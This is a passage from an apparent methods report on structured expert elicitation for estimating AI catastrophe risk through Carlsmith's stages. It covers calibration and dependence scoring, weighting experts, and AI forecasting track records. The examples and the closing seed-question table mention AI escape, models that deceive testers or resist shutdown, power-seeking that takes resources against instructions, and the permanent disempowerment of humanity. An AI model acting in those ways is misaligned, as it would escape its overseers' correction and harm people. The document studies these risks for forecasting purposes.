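"Given A" can sound like "because of A", which can push an expert's answer up when they see a causal story leading from A to B. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked people to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equal if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, and 75 people said they were equal. But 69 said the first was higher, and only 21 said the second was. Some of them may have misread the question, though that wouldn't easily explain why so many more favored the causal direction, from mother to daughter.

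The same reading can push an answer down when there is no such story. An expert may think that overruling a safety team at one company doesn't cause an escape at another, and so leave her probability of an escape unchanged. She would then miss that the overruling is evidence of fierce competition, a shared cause that makes escapes more likely everywhere. Werner and colleagues warn that even textbooks encourage this mistake by describing independence as one variable having "no effect" on another.

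Asking in the other direction can expose both errors. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B).

If A and B each have a 40% chance, the probability of B given A must equal the probability of A given B. An expert who says 70% for the first and 45% for the second has implied two different probabilities that both happen, 28% and 18%, and needs to decide which she believes. Before answering again, she can list reasons why A might be a sign of B without causing it. Werner and colleagues also suggest prompting experts to consider alternative scenarios and including people from different backgrounds, who probably won't all start with the same causal story.

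Some errors make dependence look too strong. Chapman and Chapman (1969) found that clinicians saw links between symptoms and personality traits where none existed. People judging from records whether a symptom and a disease are related also give too much weight to cases where both are present. If an expert remembers a company that cut its testing and then had a serious incident, the analyst can also ask for examples of companies that cut testing and had no incident, careful companies that had one, and careful companies that had none.

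### Updating too little on a chain of surprises

People tend to change their probabilities less than the evidence warrants. In an experiment by DuCharme (1970), participants who judged a person's sex from their height underestimated how many tall people were men. That experiment and the one with coloured balls each involved a single step, but an expert judging the fifth stage of a catastrophe has to update on four earlier events.

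One remedy is to have the expert judge the strength of each piece of evidence and leave the updating to the analyst. In the two-worlds example, the expert would say how likely the hard world is initially, and how many times more likely each stage is in the hard world than in the easy one. The analyst multiplies the initial odds of the hard world by these ratios, so the expert never has to imagine all four surprises at once. This works only if the two worlds capture most of what links the stages.

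Another method is to ask experts to imagine that the earlier stages have happened and explain why: "It is 2045. Companies can build APS systems cheaply and have strong reasons to do so. Safe systems have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and some systems in use have caused a trillion dollars of damage. How did this come about?" *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (Werner, 2018) describes a procedure of this kind, in which experts map out scenarios before giving any numbers. In the terrorism example, the expert first reasoned backwards from an extreme year in Central Asia to the events that might have caused it, then forwards from those events to their effects in Western Europe. For AI, the expert would reason backwards from the earlier stages to their likely causes, then consider how those causes would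 affect the next stage.

Stories can inflate an expert's estimates, because people give higher probabilities to events they can easily imagine. Lagnado and Sloman (2006) found that most participants thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had several heart attacks *and* be over 55 than to have had several heart attacks. An analyst should therefore ask for at least two different histories and have the expert continue each in two ways, one where the next stage happens and one where it doesn't. The terrorism example used the procedure with only one expert, so it is not evidence that stories make answers more accurate.

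Changing the order of the questions may also help, because an expert who has just given B a 40% chance may stay near that figure when asked how likely B is given A. O'Hagan demonstrated this kind of anchoring with about 180 people on his courses. He asked them for the probability that England and Wales had more than 2 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability of more than 8 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Experts still have to give marginal probabilities before their final conditional answers, but half the panel could first answer a trial version of the conditional questions, with the earlier stages described in full. If this group ends up with much higher conditional probabilities than the rest, anchoring is a likely reason.

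Finally, the analyst can ask for joint probabilities and calculate the conditional probability from them. Suppose the expert gives a 10% chance that the first four stages all happen and an 8% chance that all five do. Her implied probability of the fifth stage, given the first four, is 8% / 10% = 80%. If she said 50% when asked directly, she should explain the difference. The 80% isn't necessarily the better figure, since small errors in the joint probabilities can change their ratio a lot. If she had said 7% instead of 8%, the result would be 70%.

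## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Experts' answers can be consistent but wrong. The Classical Model tests experts' accuracy with seed questions, which ask about quantities whose values are already known. Scoring experts on yes/no events, or on how events depend on each other, requires different methods and usually more questions.

### The calibration score

For each seed question, an expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which are the numbers she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. The 50% quantile is her median. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a panel on food-borne illness, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. If an expert answered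 50, 300 and 900, the true number would fall between her 5% quantile and her median.

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest. Write *p* for these expected shares, *s* for the shares that actually occur and *N* for the number of questions. The relative information of *s* with respect to *p* measures how far apart they are:

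I(*s* | *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

I(*s* | *p*) is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defines the calibration score as a p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would get a value of 2*N* × I(*s* | *p*) at least as large as the one observed. With many questions, 2*N* × I(*s* | *p*) follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches get by chance. With ten questions, this distribution is only a rough approximation, because just half an answer is expected in each outer bin.

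Suppose an expert called Ada answers ten seed questions. One true value falls below her 5% quantile, four between that and her median, five between her median and her 95% quantile, and none above her 95% quantile.

| Bin | Expected share | Ada's share | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 5% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 5% quantile to median | 45% | 40% | −0.047 |
| Median to 95% quantile | 45% | 50% | 0.053 |
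| Above the 95% quantile | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.075 |

Multiplying 0.075 by 2 × 10 gives 1.50. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time, so Ada's calibration score is 0.68. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, which an expert gets when the counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1.

Another expert, Cora, has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six true values fell outside her 90% ranges, which should have missed only one, and her score is about 0.002. A third, Ben, has counts of 1, 8, 1 and 0. His ranges contained nine of the ten true values, as 90% ranges should, but nine of the ten were below his medians. This tendency to guess too high lowers his score to 0.055.

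The same mismatch between observed and expected shares lowers the score more when there are more questions. If Ada had answered 20 questions and got counts of 2, 8, 10 and 0, her score would drop from 0.68 to 0.39. Cooke therefore recommends using the smaller number of questions for everyone when comparing scores from tests of different lengths. The score also doesn't measure how far an answer misses. A true value just above the 95% quantile falls in the same bin as one a thousand times larger, which is a weakness when extreme outcomes matter.

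Cooke and colleagues looked at 530 experts in 49 studies carried out since 2006. About three-quarters of the experts would fail this test at the 5% level, even though the questions came from their own fields.

### Information and weights

The information score penalises experts who avoid Cora's mistake by giving very wide ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it a little at both ends, usually by 10%. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within her bins and compares the result with an even spread over the whole interval. If *rᵢ* is the fraction of the interval that bin *i* covers, the score for that question is

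Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*).

On an interval from 0 to 100, quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 have an information score of 0.04, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions. For quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the calculation uses logarithms. The interval depends on the other panel members' answers, so information scores from different studies aren't comparable.

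An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. The table assumes that on every question Ada gives a range like 30 to 70, while Ben and Cora give ranges like 40 to 60.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.376 | 85% |
| Ben | 0.055 | 1.15 | 0.064 | 14% |
| Cora | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.5% |

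Ben and Cora are twice as informative as Ada, but that hardly helps them, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. Cooke designed the weights this way so that information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

Finally, experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off get no weight. This makes honesty the best strategy in the long run, because without a cut-off an expert might be able to raise her expected weight by misstating her beliefs. The theory doesn't determine how high the cut-off should be, so the analyst tries different values, builds the weighted average of the experts' distributions for each, and scores that average on the seed questions as if it were another expert. She keeps the cut-off whose average has the highest product of calibration and information scores. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.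 Some analysts also calculate separate weights for each question, so that an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic counts for less there.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Weighting experts by performance takes more work than weighting them equally. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two methods in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights did better in all but one study. But the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, which gave performance weights an unfair advantage.

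The answers to the questions a study is really about seldom become known, so researchers calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the others. Robert Clemen was the first to do this for the Classical Model. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

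Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well and get equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%, and that forecast is then scored on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. Over all ten tosses, the recalculated forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that the 50% forecast does.

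The bias is real, but the example exaggerates it because the two experts are exactly tied. If one expert were clearly better, removing a question would barely change the weights. Cooke also complains that Lin and Cheng's scores often don't match the published ones. For six of their first 28 studies, he couldn't work out which study they had used.

Later tests held back more questions at once. Cooke split the questions from 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke chose to use 80% of the questions to set the weights.

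| Test | Questions used to set the weights | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 42 of 49 studies |

Using 80% of the questions to set the weights favors performance weights somewhat. When Colson and Cooke used only 20%, performance weights did better in only 19 of the 33 studies. But weights based on two or three questions are mostly noise, and nobody would use them in practice. A more serious limitation is that a study with ten seed questions has only two left for each test.

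The tests compare weighting methods on the product of calibration and information, and performance weights came out ahead because their distributions were narrower. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions in the 49 studies was 0.43, lower than the 0.54 for equal weights. (An expert whose probabilities were exactly right would average 0.5.) An engineer choosing a design might well accept slightly worse calibration for much narrower ranges, but someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe has less reason to, since a range that is too narrow may leave out the outcomes that matter most.

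Performance weights also bring the central estimate closer to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues found that, on held-back questions, the median of the performance-weighted combination was closer to the truth than that of the equally weighted one 74% of the time. Cooke and colleagues compared both combinations with a simple average of the experts' medians. The average's typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one. They call these reductions of 65% and 46%, but the ratios mean that the errors were 39% and 32% smaller. Most of the improvement therefore comes from eliciting and combining whole distributions, which an analyst can do without scoring the experts. Cooke and colleagues also seem to have used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

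Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments can show whether weighting experts unequally is useful. They doubt that anyone can measure real expertise reliably enough to base weights on it. Cooke (2015) replies in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that their evaluation did not consider the extensive public data on experts' performance.

Part of this dispute is whether some experts are really better than others or were just lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. Shuffling spreads the bad answers around, so if some people really are better, the shuffled panels should contain fewer good scores than the real ones. In 20 panels, the average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would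 be expected to produce two or three such panels. The researchers estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

So experts differ consistently across seed questions. This doesn't fully answer Bolger and Rowe, because the shuffled answers all came from seed questions, and skill at those may not carry over to events decades away. For AI catastrophe, the strongest reason to use seed questions is that they identify people like Cora, whose 90% ranges miss the true answer most of the time, and there is less reason to use them to give Ada six times Ben's weight.

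### When the answers are probabilities

The stages of a catastrophe are yes/no events, so an expert gives each stage a single probability, such as 40%, rather than quantiles. Forecasters usually score such answers with the Brier score, (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

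The Brier score rewards honesty. If an expert believes an event has probability *q* and states *p*, she expects to score

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A simpler rule might pay her in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened. But if she believed 70%, she would expect to earn 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), and would do best by saying 100%.

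Another rule that rewards honest answers is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. It differs most from the Brier score for events that seem very unlikely. Suppose an event happens after one expert gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. If the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters for the overall estimate, the logarithmic score is the better choice.

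Cooke has argued strongly against adding up scores of this kind to judge experts. Someone who gives every toss of an unknown coin a 50% chance of heads gets a Brier score of 0.25 each time, whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. Her average score is the same in both cases, even though her probabilities were right in the first and badly wrong in the second.

Grouping the forecasts by stated probability solves this problem. For a group of forecasts at *p*, of which a share *s* come true, the average Brier score splits into two parts:

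(*p* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*).

The first part measures calibration. The second part is low when the expert has sorted events into those that nearly always happen and those that hardly ever do. The coin forecaster scores 0 + 0.25 if there are 50 heads, and 0.25 + 0 if there are 100.

Here is a record of 60 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
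| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

This forecaster looks overconfident. Events she called 10% likely happened 20% of the time, and events she called 90% likely happened 75% of the time. Her average Brier score is 0.210, made up of 0.012 for calibration and 0.198 for refinement. The calibration term looks small, and its size alone doesn't show whether she is miscalibrated or was just unlucky.

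To find the Classical Model's p-value, the analyst calculates 2*n* × I(*s* | *p*) for each group of *n* forecasts, using the shares that happened and didn't happen, and adds up the results. The three groups give 1.78, 0.20 and 3.69, or 5.67 in total. With three groups there are again three degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.13. After 60 forecasts, what looks like clear overconfidence could easily be chance. If the expert made 180 forecasts with the same observed shares, the p-value would be 0.0007.

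### How many resolved questions a test needs

The number of forecasts needed depends on the size of the error the analyst wants to detect. The figures below give the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the error with a one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming all the forecasts state the same probability.

| Stated probability | True frequency | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
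| 50% | 60% | 150 |
| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 or more |

An analyst can learn very little about an expert from ten questions. If an expert gives ten events a 10% chance each and three of them happen, the p-value is still 0.07. Small probabilities are the hardest to test. An expert who gives a stage 1% when it should be 2% would halve the overall estimate, and the analyst would need hundreds of resolved questions to detect the error.

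These figures assume that the questions are independent, which is unlikely for questions about AI. If progress in one year is faster than people expected, many forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 60 forecasts all state the same probability, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. For testing calibration, they are worth

60 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 9

independent forecasts. Shared causes therefore make it harder to score the experts as well as harder to multiply their answers. An analyst gets more from questions on different subjects, resolved in different years, than from a long list about one year's AI models.

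Conditional forecasts resolve even more slowly. A forecast of B given A can be scored only if A happens. If the conditions have a 20% chance on average, the analyst has to ask 350 questions to get 70 that can be scored.

Scoring experts takes fewer seed questions when the questions ask about quantities. Cora's overconfidence was obvious after ten, partly because each answer tests three probabilities at once and partly because experts' ranges are often far too narrow. An analyst with few questions might therefore use quantities as seeds even though the stages are yes/no events. This assumes that people who are good at giving ranges are also good at giving probabilities. Even a small set of yes/no questions would at least expose anyone who is wildly wrong.

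### Scoring judgments of dependence

None of these scores tests whether an expert understands how quantities vary together. Someone could give perfect ranges for the flow of two rivers without knowing that both rivers flood in the same week. Oswaldo Morales-Nápoles and Daniël Worm therefore proposed a dependence-calibration score, which compares the correlations an expert gives for a set of quantities with the correlations in data she hasn't seen.

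Write the true correlations as a matrix R₁, a square table with one row and one column for each quantity, and the expert's as R₂. The Hellinger distance measures how different the two joint distributions are, assuming that both have the bell-curve form of a Gaussian copula:

d = √(1 − |R₁|^¼ |R₂|^¼ / |½R₁ + ½R₂|^½).

The vertical bars stand for the determinant, a single number calculated from a matrix. It is 1 if all the quantities are uncorrelated and 0 if one of them is completely determined by the others. The score is 1 − d, so it is 1 if and only if the expert gets every correlation right.

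For two quantities with correlation *r*, the determinant is 1 − *r*². Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and the expert says 0.3. The determinants are 0.51 and 0.91. The average of the two matrices has a correlation of 0.5 and a determinant of 0.75. Then

d = √(1 − (0.51 × 0.91)^¼ / 0.75^½) = √(1 − 0.825/0.866) = 0.22,

and the score is 0.78. Other answers to the same question score as follows.

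| Expert's answer (truth 0.7) | Score |
|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 |

An expert who assumes independence still gets a seemingly good score of 0.69, but the same assumption would be a serious mistake in a staged estimate. For two stages that each have a 40% probability, with a copula correlation of 0.7 between them, assuming independence lowers the estimated joint probability from about 28% to 16%.

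The score also penalizes overstating a strong correlation more than understating it. If the true correlation is 0.7, an answer of 0.9 scores worse than an answer of 0.3, although it is closer to the truth. This is reasonable for describing a joint distribution, because a correlation of 0.9 rules out many combinations that a correlation of 0.7 allows. But it is a drawback for an analyst who worries that experts see too little dependence, because the score penalizes that error less.

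Scores also fall as the number of quantities grows. If every pair of quantities has a correlation of 0.7, an expert who assumes independence scores 0.69 with two quantities and 0.23 with nine. An analyst can therefore compare experts' scores only if the experts judged the same set of quantities.

### Seven experts and a river

*Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025) used the score in a study of floods on the river Meuse. Seven experts on rivers and flood risk first estimated the flow that each of ten tributaries reaches once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years. They then judged how strongly the tributaries' peak flows are correlated.

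Each expert drew a network of arrows between the tributaries and gave every arrow a correlation. Software calculated the remaining correlations and prevented contradictory answers. The researchers had feared that ten tributaries would be too many, but the experts finished within half an hour. At their own suggestion, the experts could also view scatter plots illustrating different correlations, which they found more intuitive than graphs of conditional probabilities.

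The researchers compared the answers with measurements from 106 flood events. They left out one tributary, the Sambre, because including it would have reduced the usable events to 46. That left nine tributaries and 36 correlations. The table also shows each expert's Classical Model calibration score for the estimates of flow in single tributaries.

| Expert | Dependence score | Calibration on single quantities |
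|---|---|---|
| E | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| F | 0.41 | 0.00000005 |
| D | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.00000002 |
| G | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| A | 0.17 | 0.0008 |

Rongen and colleagues compared the experts' dependence scores with those of randomly generated networks that had no negative correlations. Only 5% of the random networks scored above 0.15, but all seven experts did. By comparison, only two of the seven passed the usual 5% test on single quantities. The dependence result is encouraging, but the baseline is easy to beat, since anybody who knows that neighbouring rivers tend to flood together should score higher than a random network.

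Weighting the experts by their dependence scores made almost no difference. The equally weighted average of their correlations scored 0.439 and the performance-weighted average 0.437, both close to the best expert's 0.444. Keeping only experts E and F raised the score to 0.468, but the researchers picked that cut-off knowing the right answer. The number of experts mattered more than which experts were included. Every group of four scored between 0.35 and 0.50.

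One reason is that the best dependence score is less than three times the worst, whereas the calibration scores differ by a factor of about 30 million. Another is that the experts' errors cancelled out. Expert A overestimated the correlation between the tributaries, and most of the others underestimated it. When the researchers searched for the best possible weights, expert A got a large share despite having the lowest score. Weights became more useful when the researchers added an invented expert with very poor answers, so scoring experts on dependence seems to help mainly by identifying people who should not be on the panel.

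### Are the same people good at both?

In the river study, the rank correlation between experts' scores for dependence and their scores for single quantities was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.64. Expert F, for example, had the second-best score for dependence and the second-worst for single quantities.

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, found a similar result in an exercise at Delft University of Technology using air-pollution data from Alabama. The best calibrated of the 14 participants, by far, had a calibration score of 0.71 but scored only 0.12 on dependence for one version of the model and 0.09 for the other. The Classical Model would have given this person all the weight in a group of seven. The best dependence score, 0.87, came from someone with a calibration score of 0.0006, whose correlations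 were about as close to the truth as one could expect from a sample of 300 observations.

Each of the two groups judged two versions of the model, giving four comparisons of the rankings. The rank correlations between calibration and dependence scores are about 0.18, 0.21, −0.32 and −0.13. These figures don't support Rongen and colleagues' description of the exercise as finding that the two skills generally go together, but they don't show that the skills are unrelated either. With seven people, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so a moderate link could easily go undetected.

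Performance weights looked better in the pollution exercise than on the Meuse. Weighting experts by their dependence scores raised the combined score from 0.66 to 0.95, from 0.37 to 0.60 and from 0.37 to 0.52 in three cases, and changed it little in the fourth. However, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same correlations they were scoring. In two of the four cases this meant picking the best expert, so the combination with performance weights could hardly have scored worse than the one without them.

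An analyst should therefore test experts' judgments of dependence separately from their calibration on single quantities. Choosing experts on calibration alone could have removed expert F from the Meuse panel and left the pollution estimates entirely to one of the worst judges of dependence. The evidence comes from only 21 people judging physical measurements, but there is no comparable evidence that the two skills go together.

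For yes/no stages, the analyst can score pairs of events by counting how often both happen, only one does or neither does. If an expert's probabilities for the single events are accurate, the analyst needs roughly 8 divided by the square of the correlation between the events, in resolved pairs, to distinguish her forecast from independence. For the expert who gave A and B a 40% chance each, and B a 70% chance given A, the correlation is 0.5, so about 30 pairs would be enough. With a correlation of 0.2, it would take about 200. The pairs must also be independent of each other, so the analyst could not use 30 pairs of AI events from the same year.

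## How well people have forecast AI so far

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters who answered his questions gave their estimates without first taking a test on AI. Researchers have scored other groups of specialists and superforecasters on AI questions with known answers. Most of those questions were about what AI systems would soon be able to do, and most of the forecasts were too low.

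### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Four AI results surprised both the superforecasters and the specialists.

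| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

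Multiplying the superforecasters' figures, as if the results were independent, gives a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. The specialists' figures give 1 in 500. But rapid general progress in AI would make all four results more likely, and the superforecasters' figures are consistent with a joint probability as high as 2.3%, the lowest of their four individual figures. Those individual figures were too low, but assuming independence would have introduced a far larger error.

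The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million.

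Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate when specialists answered questions in their own field. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. An analyst could include such a rule's forecast for stage 1 as one more forecast in the panel.

### Later forecasts

Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Some of their forecasts already look far too low.

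| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI saturates FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030 | 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected it | 94% score by September 2026 |
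| AI substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 | Experts 60% likely | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

The programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 33% is only 5 of 15 problems, so a few more or fewer solutions would change it a lot. The task lengths come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The testing organisation METR measures task length by how long a human expert would need, and it published the 3.1-hour result three days before that survey closed. The two mathematics forecasts come from the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

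Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panelist, looks back over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and compares how well several groups forecast AI. He ranks superforecasters and the public as furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's figures the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took six to 18. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

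Todd also scored his own five formal forecasts. Three fell within his stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many forecasters could have compromised in this way for the same reason, which would explain why so many erred in the same direction.

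One of Carlsmith's reviewers, Eli Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress first published in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. METR's measure of task length grew at between 0.66 and 1.04 times the expected pace, depending on the version of the forecast. Todd estimates that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. This is a good record, but the questions it covers bear mostly on Carlsmith's first two stages.

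### A panel that erred in both directions

Not every group underestimated AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast that year's results, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. They expected fast progress, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to something like extinction.

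The forecasters' median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high for a software repair test (88%, against an actual 80.9%) and too low for a hacking test (62%, against 82%). They did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual 0.6%.

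An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications. An analyst therefore can't assume that every forecast about AI is too low, because the direction of the error depends on the subject and on who is forecasting.

### Why shared errors don't cancel

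If everyone on a panel underestimates the speed of AI progress, they will put the probability of stage 1 (APS systems become possible) too low. They may also put stage 2 (strong incentives to build them) too low, because weaker systems earn less money, and stages 3 and 5 too low, because they imagine that people will have more years to solve alignment and respond to failures. These errors all lower the product of the stage probabilities, whereas independent errors would partly cancel because some would be too high and others too low.

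Adding more forecasters removes much of the random error but leaves the error they share. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. Recruiting from more professions may not help either. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

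It is harder to tell whether forecasters have a lasting bias or were unlucky once. Someone who correctly gave rapid progress a 10% chance in 2022 would still have a 10% chance of looking badly wrong on a whole set of benchmarks, so misses in separate years are better evidence of bias. LEAP's panelists had several years of surprises to learn from, and their forecasts were still too low. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

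Even a lasting bias about speed matters less for a distant deadline. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats strong professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If the panelists do agree by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 60% is close to Carlsmith's 65% for stage 1 by 2070, though his definition of an APS system is less demanding. Moving all of LEAP's dates five years earlier would add only a few percentage points by 2070.

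Anyone borrowing such figures should check what question the panelists answered. LEAP's organisers first reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would later choose that description of the world, which is not the probability of rapid progress. They corrected the report after readers pointed this out.

### Seed questions for each stage

Forecasts about benchmarks and revenue test people's judgment on the early stages, but they are a much weaker test of judgment about whether humanity could correct a powerful system that was working against it. The table lists possible seed questions for each of Carlsmith's stages.

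| Stage | Possible seed questions | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | How long a task will AI complete 80% of the time by next June? What will it cost? | Good |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | What will the largest AI companies earn next year? What share of work hours will involve AI? | Good |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | In how many of the next ten major models will outside testers find deception or resistance to shutdown? Will the next version still have a fault that testers found in this one? | Partial, because a system may behave differently in tests and in use |
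| 4. Unintended power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | How many companies will report that an AI system took resources or access against instructions? What will the costliest case be? | Weak, because the losses would be far smaller |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment of humanity | None. The nearest is how quickly a company will withdraw a system after a serious failure | Very weak, because people can still switch that system off |
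| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | None | None, because the answer depends partly on values |

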